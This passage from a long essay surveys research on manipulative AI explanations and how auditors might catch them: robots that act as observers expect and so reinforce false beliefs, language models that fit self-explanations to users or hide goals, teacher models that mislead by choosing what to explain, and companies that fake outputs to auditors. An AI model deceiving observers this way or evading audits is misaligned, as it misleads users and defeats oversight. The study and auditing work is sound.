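The judgment limits that selection to some extent. The lender in the example used the applicant's postcode, so on a natural reading it would have to tell her so and explain how it used it. But neither the press release nor the Austrian letter specifies which counterfactuals a company must report or how it should rank them. The lender might list income, debt and postcode as the data it used, briefly describe the scoring, and still give only the counterfactual about income. The applicant would know that her postcode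 played a part, but not that a different one would have got her the loan.

If the lender withholds information as a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Depending on what the lender hands over, the authority or court might be able to work out how a different postcode would have affected the decision.

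## Systems that model the person they explain themselves to

The lender that picked a convenient counterfactual explanation was describing a separate model. An AI system that acts or talks in front of people can make a similar choice about itself. If it can predict what someone expects or already knows, it can use that prediction to decide what to do or say.

### Acting as the observer expects

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe mathematically a robot that someone is watching. In their example, a floor manager sees an office robot and thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. She also allows a small probability that it is doing something she hasn't thought of. The paper represents this possibility as an extra hypothesis, M⁰, under which every route is equally likely.

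When the manager sees the robot take a route τ, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The explicability of the route is proportional to

1 − P(M⁰ | τ)

This is the total probability she gives to the goals she already had in mind. A route is explicable if one of those goals accounts for it.

Suppose the robot is going to empty the bins, which the manager hasn't considered. In this made-up example, she starts with a probability of 0.45 for coffee, 0.45 for mail and 0.10 for something else.

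| | Direct route to the bins | Detour past the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this route if the goal is coffee | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Probability of this route if the goal is mail | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Probability of this route under M⁰ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Her belief in coffee afterwards | 9% | 90% |
| Her belief in mail afterwards | 9% | 9% |
| Her belief in something else afterwards | 82% | 1% |

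A robot designed to be explicable takes the detour. The manager isn't surprised, and she ends up 99% sure that the robot is doing one of two things, when it is doing neither.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) accept in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* that such behaviour can count as deceptive, because it reinforces a wrong idea of the robot. They suggest that one could call it a white lie, since it aims only to make the interaction easier. They also describe a milder version, in which the robot considers only the routes that are best for its real goal and takes the one that best fits the observer's expectations. If two equally short routes lead to the bins, the robot takes the one that passes the coffee machine. They call this lying by omission, and it closely resembles the lender's choice among true explanations.

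Their formula for deception is −P(Mᴿ | τ), where Mᴿ is the model that really drives the robot, so the score rises as the observer's belief in the truth falls. In the example, the manager never considered the bins, so P(Mᴿ | τ) is zero and both routes get the maximum score, even though the direct one would alert her that she had missed something. Explicability is more informative here because an explicable robot tries to increase the observer's total belief in her specific hypotheses. When all of those hypotheses are false, that total measures how badly the robot has misled her.

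The white-lie defence is strongest when a robot has no way to tell the manager about the bins, the situation Sreedharan and colleagues have in mind, and much weaker for a system that can talk. They also mention a hypothesis that people are less surprised by odd behaviour the second time. If that's right, the honest robot would surprise the manager mainly on the first day, while the other robot would make its detour every day.

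The 2020 paper includes small online experiments on how people interpret a robot's route. In one, participants saw a roundabout route that, under earlier theories, would be strong evidence that the robot was fetching coffee, but 27 of 30 said it was after neither coffee nor mail. When the robot took a more natural route, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee. The instructions mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the map included a plant and a bin, reminders that an observer in a real office might not get. Still, the result suggests that people will give up a false expectation when a robot's behaviour clearly contradicts it, though a robot that matches the expectation gives them no such evidence.

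The experiments didn't test whether anyone could detect such a robot. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that an observer can't tell behaviour that leads her to a true conclusion from behaviour that leads her to a false one. Their theory also assumes that the observer doesn't expect the robot to take her beliefs into account. A manager who knew that the robot was trying to look normal would learn less from seeing it pass the coffee machine.

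### Language models that teach people about themselves

A language model can explain itself in conversation and adjust the explanation as it learns more about the user. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want developers to use this ability. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model forms a picture over several turns of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers help without waiting for the right question. The aim is to help the user understand the model better. In Bayesian Teaching, such a picture of the user is called a learner model.

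They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers study a network's internal parts. They argue that a model that knows nothing about its user has to guess what to explain or explain everything at length. A user who wants to chat casually about string theory would have to keep reminding the model that they have never studied physics.

Their larger concern is that people will fall behind as models improve. They point to earlier work in which researchers taught chess grandmasters new concepts drawn from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. A conversational version might find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability. This example is hypothetical, like the others in the paper, which argues for a research programme rather than reporting an experiment.

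One objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, whereas a rule summary or a highlighted image looks the same to everyone. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a report at the end. That would help, but the report would come from the same model as the conversation. If a judge and a defendant each asked about a bail decision, they could get different accounts, each fitted to what that person already believed. Checking for this would require both conversations.

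Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is hard to evaluate. The user's replies shape the explanation, so different people receive different explanations, and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or isolate what caused a result. They suggest using other language models to stand in for users during development, and testing whether real users can predict the model's judgements in new cases.

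A prediction test can miss a false explanation, as it did in Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example. Kim and colleagues imagine a model telling a user that it prefers flowery answers. Suppose the model actually prefers long answers, and most of the flowery answers in the test are also long. The user would predict the model's ratings well but misunderstand the reason for them.

### How much a picture of the learner helps

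In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether a language model teaches better when it models its student. The student was also a language model, and both were small by today's standards. The teacher explained general knowledge and arithmetic rather than its own workings.

In the main experiment, the student answered yes-or-no questions that required several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Normally it wrote its own reasoning and then answered, but when the teacher provided an explanation, it answered from that instead. The teacher could explain only a limited share of the questions, so it had to choose those where an explanation would help most.

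To choose, the teacher first saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. It then imitated the student on each new question and calculated

expected utility = ĉ_post − ĉ_pre

Here ĉ_pre is the student's predicted confidence in the correct answer without help, and ĉ_post is its predicted confidence with help. If an explanation is predicted to raise the student's confidence from 0.3 to 0.8, its expected utility is 0.5. If it would raise the student's confidence only from 0.9 to 0.95, the utility is 0.05, and the teacher would do better to explain something else. The table shows the student's accuracy under three ways of choosing what to explain.

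| Share of questions explained | Random choice | Highest utility, teacher has the correct answers | Highest utility, teacher relies on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 60.4% | 67.8% | 62.3% |
| 40% | 61.1% | 71.3% | 62.4% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| 80% | 64.3% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| All | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

When the teacher had the correct answers, it helped the student more by explaining 40% of the questions than by explaining all of them, because it could withhold the harmful explanations, though it could also have just given the student the answers. Without the answers, the teacher's choice of questions was little better than a random one, and the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. But a much larger teacher, relying on its own answers, raised another student's accuracy from 61.1% to 66.2% by explaining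 a fifth of the questions. Explaining a random fifth raised it to 62.3%.

Saha and colleagues also showed the teacher examples of explanations that had corrected the student's mistakes, so that it could fit its wording to that student. With the larger teacher explaining a fifth of the questions, this added 2.4 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Most of the benefit of modelling the student therefore came from deciding what to explain rather than how to phrase it.

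Saha and colleagues then made the teacher harmful by reversing the ranking, so that it explained the questions where its help had the lowest expected utility. Once it had explained 60% of them, the student did no better than chance. In a separate test, they gave the teacher wrong answers and false explanations to imitate, and the student's accuracy was 2 points lower than with ordinary explanations. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but choosing which questions to explain seems to have done far more damage than prompting the teacher to write falsehoods.

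People have more protection than this student did because they can ignore a bad explanation, while the experiment made the student answer from whatever explanation it received. When the student reported its real confidence, so that the teacher didn't have to predict it, explaining a fifth of the questions well raised accuracy to 76.6%. The teacher's predictions were therefore far from perfect, and more accurate ones would probably also have let a misleading teacher do more harm with the reversed ranking.

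### Whether a model can report its own reasons

Saha and colleagues' teacher explained facts about the world, which researchers could check against an answer key. A model explaining itself needs accurate information about its own workings. Kim and colleagues doubt that models have much of this information, writing, "Models do not know why they behave as they do." They compare models to native speakers who talk fluently but can't state the rules of their grammar.

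In the 2026 study *Would this change your answer?*, models' self-explanations were confident but often wrong, which is direct evidence against treating a model's account as a record of causes. However, the self-explanations in Hong and Roth's 2026 study did help others predict a model's answers.

The findings are compatible, because an explanation can improve predictions without identifying the right causes. Suppose a language model advises on bail, and its explanation lists missed court dates and prior arrests as the main factors and says that race made no difference. If the main factors are roughly right but race did matter, the explanation will help someone who knew nothing about the model predict its advice, but it could mislead someone who had already noticed the effect of race in past decisions. This may be why the explanations in *Would this change your answer?* helped weak predictors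 but made strong ones less accurate.

A model can therefore mislead a user without intending to. If its account of itself is wrong, a good picture of the user will only help it pass the mistake on. Kim and colleagues suggest that the user and the model work out the reasons together, with the user asking what the model would do in hypothetical cases. The user would learn more by submitting each case as an input in a new conversation. Asking the model what it would do tests only its prediction of itself, and in the same conversation, the explanation it has just given might influence its answer.

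### Questioning a model while changing its internals

Agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model. In 2025, Kim and colleagues judged that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a good time to develop the method. They concede that it may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully, because a conversation can miss important behaviour that the model hides. For high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals, they think inspecting the network directly may work better.

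They also propose "open-model surgery", which combines the two approaches. Researchers would disconnect or amplify parts of the network during a conversation and ask the model to explain what had changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery to find out what each area does. A deceptive model would have to give explanations that fitted both its cover story and the effects of the intervention.

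Researchers might suppress the bail model's internal signal for race. If many of its recommendations then changed, its earlier statement that race made no difference would be false. The researchers could collect this evidence without talking to the model. Talking to it might help them decide which parts to alter, though a deceptive model could point them to the wrong ones.

A contradiction would show that the explanation was wrong, but not that the model was deceptive, because an honest model that couldn't report its own reasons might fail the same way. The researchers would also need to find the part of the network that represents race, which may be hard if the information is spread across many parts.

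Kim and colleagues believe that long, probing conversations would give a deceptive model many chances to contradict itself, even without surgery on the model. The comparison with a human suspect may not hold, because a language model can reread the conversation instead of having to remember its story. Kim and colleagues propose both checks but did not test them.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

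If a model might be dishonest or wrong about itself, it matters a great deal whether users notice when its explanation is wrong. Fan and colleagues tested this with 205 people recruited online and from a US university. Each participant saw 40 exam questions on subjects such as medicine, business, history and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong.

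A language model wrote all the explanations, but the researchers told it which answer to defend, so the explanations argue for an answer and can't describe how a model arrived at it. Some cite studies or statistics, some use an analogy or work through steps, and some flatter the reader or express sympathy.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each answer and gave their main reason for the rating.

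| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

Most of the remaining ratings came from people who named their general trust in AI as the main reason.

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The difference of 0.06 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.25). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.16, so a large difference is unlikely. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats 40 ratings from one person as if they came from 40 people.

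The comparison also leaves out some of the people who noticed a mistake. Someone who recognised that a medical answer was wrong would probably give prior knowledge as the reason for a low rating, and so wouldn't count among those who relied on the explanation. Across all ratings, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones on a seven-point scale. That gap is still small, but it shows that participants as a whole were slightly harder to mislead than the headline result suggests.

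Prior knowledge only partly protected people against wrong answers. Those who relied on it rated right answers 1.29 points higher than wrong ones, but they still rated wrong answers 4.47 on average, above the midpoint of the scale. Some of them must have been mistaken about what they knew.

Question difficulty mattered more. On easy questions, wrong answers received an average trust rating of 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers about 0.2 points more than right ones. The subject made a difference too.

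| Subject | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People may have had no easy way to check a confident medical claim with a citation, whereas in mathematics they could sometimes follow the argument and find the error.

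Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations persuade best when they resemble expert communication. Citations and statistics generally increased trust, and a neutral tone worked better than flattery or sympathy in most subjects. Their ranking of the 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and format is less reliable. Each combination received only about 49 ratings of wrong answers, so some probably came near the top by chance.

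They also count people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. These people trusted wrong answers more than other groups did, at 4.61, but they trusted right answers at 5.78. That difference of 1.17 points means they were better than most at telling the two apart. A system designed to make them accept a wrong answer would benefit from their general willingness to trust it, not from any special weakness for bad arguments.

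Other language models rated how trustworthy each explanation seemed, and after a manual review the researchers removed the lowest-rated explanations and any with obvious fabrications. Someone trying to deceive people might realistically do the same, but the remaining explanations were not typical of what a language model writes when it is wrong, so the results don't show how convincing an ordinary mistake would be. The ratings also served as a simple learner model, since they predicted what readers in general would trust. Like Li and Yin's predictor of human decisions, this model treated all readers alike.

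To teach well, a system of the kind Kim and colleagues describe would have to infer which subjects each user doesn't understand and which claims they can't check. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that users are also most likely to accept a wrong answer in these cases.

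## Which tests would have caught each manipulation

People are most likely to accept a wrong explanation when they can't check it, so someone else has to. The table compares the seven cases and lists the tests an auditor could use on each. "Shown" means researchers ran the test against that kind of manipulation and it worked at least partly. "Inferred" means the test should work given how the manipulation works, but the evidence isn't experimental.

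| Case | What the manipulator changes | Whose expectation this meets | Did researchers measure people's beliefs? | Tests that catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail rule summary | The summary | Law students who had listed features to use and to avoid | Yes, as willingness to deploy the model | Changing only race (inferred); letting users question the model (shown, with six people) |
| Feature scores computed from a model of readers | The scores | Online participants whose decisions a network predicted | Partly: decisions and ratings, but not beliefs about how the AI works | Changing a feature and comparing the effect with its score (inferred) |
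| Fairwashed surrogate | The surrogate | A hypothetical auditor with a fairness formula | No | Agreement within subgroups (shown, with a threshold that is hard to set); computing the gap from real decisions (inferred) |
| Classifier disguised from LIME and SHAP | The model's outputs for artificial inputs | A hypothetical auditor looking for race among the top features | No | Realistic variations (shown, on some datasets); looking for surprising outputs (shown); changing race in a real record (inferred) |
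| Altered highlights | The image or the network | A hypothetical viewer who expects a sensible highlight | Not for these alterations | Disturbing the highlighted pixels (shown, on one network); changing a word outside the highlight (inferred) |
| Selected counterfactual | Nothing except which true explanation the applicant gets | A hypothetical applicant who wants practical advice | No | Recomputing the ranking under the declared rule (shown, for some rules); asking about the missing feature (inferred) |
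| System that models its observer | Its behaviour or its wording | The observer or user | Yes, in separate experiments on robot routes and on trust in answers | Submitting altered cases in new conversations (inferred); altering the network's internals (inferred) |

### Ordinary cases and altered ones

The easiest test is to measure how often an explanation matches the model's outputs on ordinary data. This would have missed the manipulation in the bail summary, which matched the model for 98.2% of defendants. It works better against classifiers disguised from LIME and SHAP, because the explanations those methods produce should be poor predictors of the classifiers' outputs for real defendants.

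An auditor can expose the bail summary by changing one feature of a defendant's record and checking whether the summary and the black box respond alike. The summary fails on that record if only one of their outputs changes. In the two-feature example that Lakkaraju and Bastani use in their proof, reversing the sign of x₂ always changes the black box's output and never changes the explanation's, so the explanation fails on every altered record despite its perfect fidelity.

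The same thing happens with Lakkaraju and Bastani's published bail rules. If the auditor changes only the race of the childless 25-year-old man with no record, the model's output changes but the summary's doesn't. Lakkaraju and Bastani didn't run this test on their summary, so the table lists the result as inferred.

One defendant whose output depends on race is enough to show that the model uses race, but a random sample may not include one. If the output depended on race for only 15 defendants in 1,000, a random audit of 50 would miss all of them about 47% of the time, and an audit of 200 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The auditor can save effort by starting with defendants for whom the summary and the model give different outputs.

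A model can also use a feature even when changing that feature alone doesn't change the output. Suppose a model labels people risky if they are Black or live in a certain postcode. For a Black defendant who lives there, changing only race or only the postcode has no effect. The auditor would have to change both, or test people who meet only one of the two conditions. If the model uses only the postcode, changing race will never have an effect, even if the postcode is a close proxy for race.

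To test altered feature scores, the auditor would change one feature, such as an applicant's occupation, and check whether the AI's output moved in the direction the score implies. Li and Yin searched for persuasive scores without looking at how the AI weighs occupation, so many of the scores should fail. The auditor would need the AI's probabilities, because changing one feature usually doesn't reverse a yes-or-no recommendation.

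### Comparing groups and choosing realistic inputs

Checking agreement within subgroups works best when a surrogate's errors fall mainly on one group, as they do in fairwashing. It might not have helped much with the bail summary, which differed from the model for only 18 defendants in 1,000. Even if 400 of the 1,000 were Black and all 18 were among them, the summary would still match the model for 95.5% of Black defendants, which many auditors would accept.

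Tests on realistic inputs stop a disguised classifier from recognising an explanation tool, but they can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together. An auditor therefore needs unrealistic inputs as well, and Carmichael and Scheirer's detector uses both kinds of input.

### Why a selected explanation passes

None of these tests would catch the lender that tells an applicant only that 4,000 euros more income would have got her the loan. Changing her income and comparing the model's responses would only confirm the explanation.

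The auditor could also change the applicant's postcode and see the model approve the loan. That would reveal something important about the model, but it wouldn't contradict the explanation, which makes no claim about postcodes. A similar test could contradict the bail summary, because the summary gives an output for every defendant, including one whose race has been changed. A counterfactual explanation covers only one change, so a company that offers nothing more leaves an auditor less to refute.

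To catch the selection, the auditor needs a rule for determining which explanation the lender should have given. Hinns and colleagues point out that even with such a rule, cherry-picking is easier to prove than to rule out. One explanation that ranks higher than the lender's is enough to prove it, but to rule it out the auditor may have to score every possible explanation, and a tool that makes random choices can keep producing new ones. Fixing the rule in advance would make cherry-picking easier to prove but not easier to rule out.

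### Do audience-independent tests block tailoring?

There is a good argument that audience-independent tests should catch these manipulations, because they compare an explanation only with the model. A manipulator can tailor an explanation by predicting what an audience such as law students will believe, but that knowledge can't make a false claim about the model true. If a court accepts only explanations that pass these tests, the manipulator has to choose from those.

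In the Bayesian Teaching example, a vendor whose model used race could name criminal record instead and leave the learner 89% sure of something false. If a test ruled out explanations that name the wrong feature, only the one naming race would be left, and the learner would end up 82% sure of the truth, whatever the vendor wanted the learner to believe. Ruling out explanations can't help the vendor mislead the learner more than before, as long as the learner interprets the remaining ones the same way.

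That last condition may not hold, because a learner who hears that an explanation has passed an audit may trust it more. Suppose she now thinks there is a 99% chance that a certified explanation names the feature the model uses. If the audit measured only fidelity, an explanation naming the record could pass by relying on a stand-in for race. She would end up 99% sure of the falsehood instead of 89%. A weak test could therefore be worse than no test if the audience thinks it is strong.

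The argument also assumes that the test covers the inputs that matter. The fidelity test didn't cover them in the bail case, and neither did LIME and SHAP in the case of the disguised classifiers. Even a test that covered every input would leave the lender free to choose among true counterfactuals. Such tests narrow the range of explanations available for tailoring, but seldom to just one.

A company that knows the test can prepare for it. Saito and colleagues' realistic version of LIME exposed the protected feature less often once the attacker had the generator, and a careful fairwasher can keep a surrogate's score below FRAUD-Detect's threshold. Choosing the exact inputs only after the company has submitted its model helps, as it does with the seeds for counterfactual searches.

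A faithful explanation can still leave someone with a false belief. The learner who was initially 90% sure that the model used criminal record still thought so after an explanation correctly named race. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose that a fair explanation system must let every group understand, contest and act on its explanations. They say that no existing metric measures this and that researchers have to study the people who receive the explanations. Two groups could get explanations that name the same features, and one group could still find them much harder to use.

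### Testing what a student learns

In some tests, a learner studies explanations and then predicts the model's outputs. These tests score the predictions against the model's actual outputs, so an explanation gets no credit for being pleasant or convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) automated this by using a second model as the learner.

They train one student on inputs labelled with the teacher model's outputs, and another on the same inputs and labels plus the explanations. Both students then predict the teacher's outputs for new inputs, with no explanations available. The value of the explanations is

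A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

where A is the share of new inputs on which a student's output matches the teacher's.

Withholding explanations during the test prevents a useless method from passing by encoding the answers in its explanations. Such a method could highlight a review's first word whenever the answer is "negative" and its second word whenever it is "positive". A student who saw the highlights during the test could read off every answer without learning anything about the teacher. The random nouns and punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool give away information in a similar way, so they should also be worthless to a student who is tested without them.

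Pruthi and colleagues first tried highlights that people had made on film reviews, and used the human answers as the teacher's outputs. The table shows how often the students' answers matched the teacher's.

| Training reviews | No explanations | Student also predicts the highlights | Student learns to attend to the highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
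| 1,200 | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |

With 600 reviews, the same highlights raised one student's score by six points but didn't improve another's. The score therefore reflects how well an explanation suits the student's way of learning, as well as how much information it contains. However, when Pruthi and colleagues compared seven automatic methods, the rankings were fairly consistent across students. Integrated gradients and a method based on the network's attention weights helped most, while plain gradients and LIME helped least.

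Automatic students can study thousands of examples, while the people in Hase and Bansal's experiment saw only 16 or 32. But automatic students can't replace people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that Pruthi and colleagues' automated study, which wasn't designed to imitate their human study, gave significantly different results from it.

A student can predict new cases correctly for the wrong reason, like the judge who memorised the surrogate in the two-feature example, so it must also be tested on altered inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this test for models that answer questions about a text. Students learn from a model's original answers, with or without the model's explanations, and then predict the model's answers after the text or question has changed.

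The ranking can depend on how researchers run the test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared the students' gains with those from a separate evaluation that used judges. For feature attributions written as template sentences, the two sets of results were weakly or even negatively correlated. An explanation that helps a reader predict one answer may not teach a student much about the model in general. An auditor who reported only one of these results might be determining which explanation ranks highest.

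Developers can also optimise explanations for this test. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimises them to teach a student to imitate the original model. That is a sensible goal if the test includes the inputs that matter. If it includes only ordinary inputs, an explanation that names x₁ scores as well as one that names x₂.

### Comparing selected material with all of it

A student test measures whether the learner ends up right about the model's outputs. Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2020), in *Teaching to Learn*, offer a different measure, which may be better suited to selected explanations. They study a teacher who gives a learner data piece by piece, and they define the manipulation level as

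Manip(z, D, θ) = d(Alg_z(D), θ)

Here θ is the conclusion the learner reaches with the teacher's help, and D is all the data. The learner's inner state, z, includes their biases and method of learning, and Alg_z(D) is what they would conclude from D alone. The distance between the two conclusions is measured by d.

Çelikok and colleagues don't apply the manipulation level to explanations of black boxes, but it transfers easily. Suppose the loan applicant hears only about income and thinks the probability that a different postcode would have got her the loan is 0.10. If she saw every counterfactual explanation, she would put it at 0.95. The manipulation level, measured as the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.85, even though the lender told her nothing false and may have followed its declared rule exactly.

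An auditor can't erase what one applicant has read, but can give different material to different people, much as the law student study did. If the conclusion being tested is whether to deploy the model, the average manipulation can be estimated as the 79-point gap in trust between students who saw the misleading summary and those who saw the model's rules.

A high manipulation level doesn't prove that the learner was harmed. In Çelikok and colleagues' main example, a system helps someone choose the variables for a statistical model. The user doesn't know that including two variables with nearly the same information makes the results hard to interpret. If the system never suggested the second variable, the user would end up with a better model than they would have built alone, so the manipulation level would be above zero. Li and Yin's helpful feature scores similarly improved people's decisions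 by pushing them towards answers they might not have reached from the original scores.

A low manipulation level doesn't prove that the learner is right, either. The level is zero for someone who would misread the full set of explanations in the same way as the selected ones. It is also zero in the two-feature example if "all of the data" means only ordinary cases, because those cases can't show which feature the model uses. An auditor should also measure how far the learner's conclusion is from the truth.

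Çelikok and colleagues prove that if a learner would draw the wrong conclusion from all the data, and the teacher can't change how the learner thinks, then the teacher must either manipulate the learner or leave them with a worse model than necessary. Teaching the learner how to interpret the data can avoid both outcomes. If the learner can reach a suitable inner state and the teacher can observe the learner's state, some teaching strategy can lead the learner to the best model without manipulation. Çelikok and colleagues therefore score a teacher partly on how well the learner does with related datasets after the teacher has gone. Their learners were simulated, and observing a real person's inner state would be much harder.

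For a court, this would mean teaching judges how feature scores work instead of hiding the scores they might misread. Teaching takes longer, which is one reason a designer might prefer to hide them.

### Formal limits on checking explanations

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many cases an auditor needs when a company reveals only decisions and explanations. They treat each explanation as a simple rule g meant to match the model f within a region R around one person's case. Its local error is the share of real cases in R for which g and f give different outputs. The auditor wants to know how many people received explanations with a local error above a chosen limit.

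The difficulty of an audit depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region that an explanation covers. If an explanation covers 1% of applicants, an auditor with 10,000 cases will see about 100 that can test it. If it covers one applicant in a million, the auditor has a 99% chance of seeing none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases required can grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, and that an auditor with enough cases can succeed when the regions are reasonably large.

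They also give an example in which accurate explanations must be extremely local. The data lie on three nested spheres, and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either has a local error of at least one-sixth or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one-billionth of the data. They expect highlights on images to be similarly local, but some rule-based explanations of simple records may cover enough people to audit.

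These results assume that the auditor receives random cases and can't choose inputs, so the lower limit applies best to applicants who pool their refusal letters. An auditor who can query the model could create as many cases as needed in an explanation's region, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that greater access might overcome the problem. The limit also concerns the worst case. Some model and set of explanations will defeat any given auditing method, but others may be easy to check. The theory doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP explanations have no clear region.

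Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that passing their audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust. Local error counts only real cases, so an explanation that named x₁ in the two-feature example would get a perfect score.

Popoola and Sheppard call explanations fair when people with the same relevant features receive the same range of explanations, regardless of their protected group. They argue that a post-hoc method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can give identical explanations for a fair model and an unfair one. They conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness".

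The proof is only a sketch, and it uses the same idea as the attack on LIME and SHAP. A company takes an unfair model and changes its outputs on the auditor's queries to match a fair model's. This works only if the queries differ from the cases the model handles in use. If the auditor draws queries from real cases and the company can't recognise them as audit queries, the model can't be fair in the audit and unfair in use. For a model with ten yes-or-no inputs, the auditor could try all 1,024 combinations.

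Another problem is that the definition judges fairness by the explanations people receive. If the method gives both models the same explanation for every person, either both models meet the definition or neither does. The claim makes more sense if "fair" refers to the model's real reasons, but then those reasons would have to be defined.

Popoola and Sheppard also say that the missing information is causal, since nobody can observe the same person as a member of another group. This makes it hard to work out how race has affected someone's income or address, but an auditor can still submit the same record twice, changing only the entry for race. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a clean SHAP report as proof that a model is fair, but it doesn't show that testing a model from the outside is useless.

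### The access each test needs

The tests that would have exposed the most manipulations also ask the most of the company.

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Fidelity on ordinary data | An explanation that gives outputs, and the model's decisions for a representative sample |
| Agreement within subgroups | The same, plus each person's group |
| Changing one feature | Permission to submit chosen inputs to the model in use |
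| Tests on realistic inputs | The same, plus real records from which to build them |
| Checks on selection | The model, explanation tool, random seeds and ranking rule |
| Student models | Thousands of explained cases, plus outputs for new and altered inputs |
| Manipulation level | The full set of explanations, and people willing to read it |

All of these tests assume that the auditor receives genuine outputs. A company could defeat the change-one-feature test by reporting the output for the original record when the auditor submits the altered one. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether an auditor could detect this general kind of substitution.

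The researchers trained about 1,500 small classifiers on made-up data with five features. For each query, the imagined developer reported either the classifier's real response or its response to a different input, chosen to make the answer wrong but plausible. The researchers then trained detectors to tell the two apart and scored each by the chance that it would rate a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random honest one, which is 0.50 for guessing.

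Detectors that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no output stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. Seeing the raw score behind the output added 0.08 on average, and seeing the last of the network's three hidden layers added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. Even with all this access, the average was only about 0.69, though that includes audits with very few queries. The researchers didn't test explanations, and a company might also learn to fake the internal data. But a rule that gives auditors only final decisions would make it hard for them to notice this trick.

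Access mattered much less when Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between two groups' average outputs. More queries reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor worried about a fairwashed surrogate may therefore do better to ask for more decisions than for the network's internals, provided the decisions are genuine.

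For language models, the researchers trained detectors to recognise lies. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and adding deeper layers helped little. With full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. They might do even worse on a model that misreports its own reasons without lying.

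Auditors often have far less access than these tests require. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation that followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers weren't allowed to query the main model involved, so they couldn't change an input to see how it responded.
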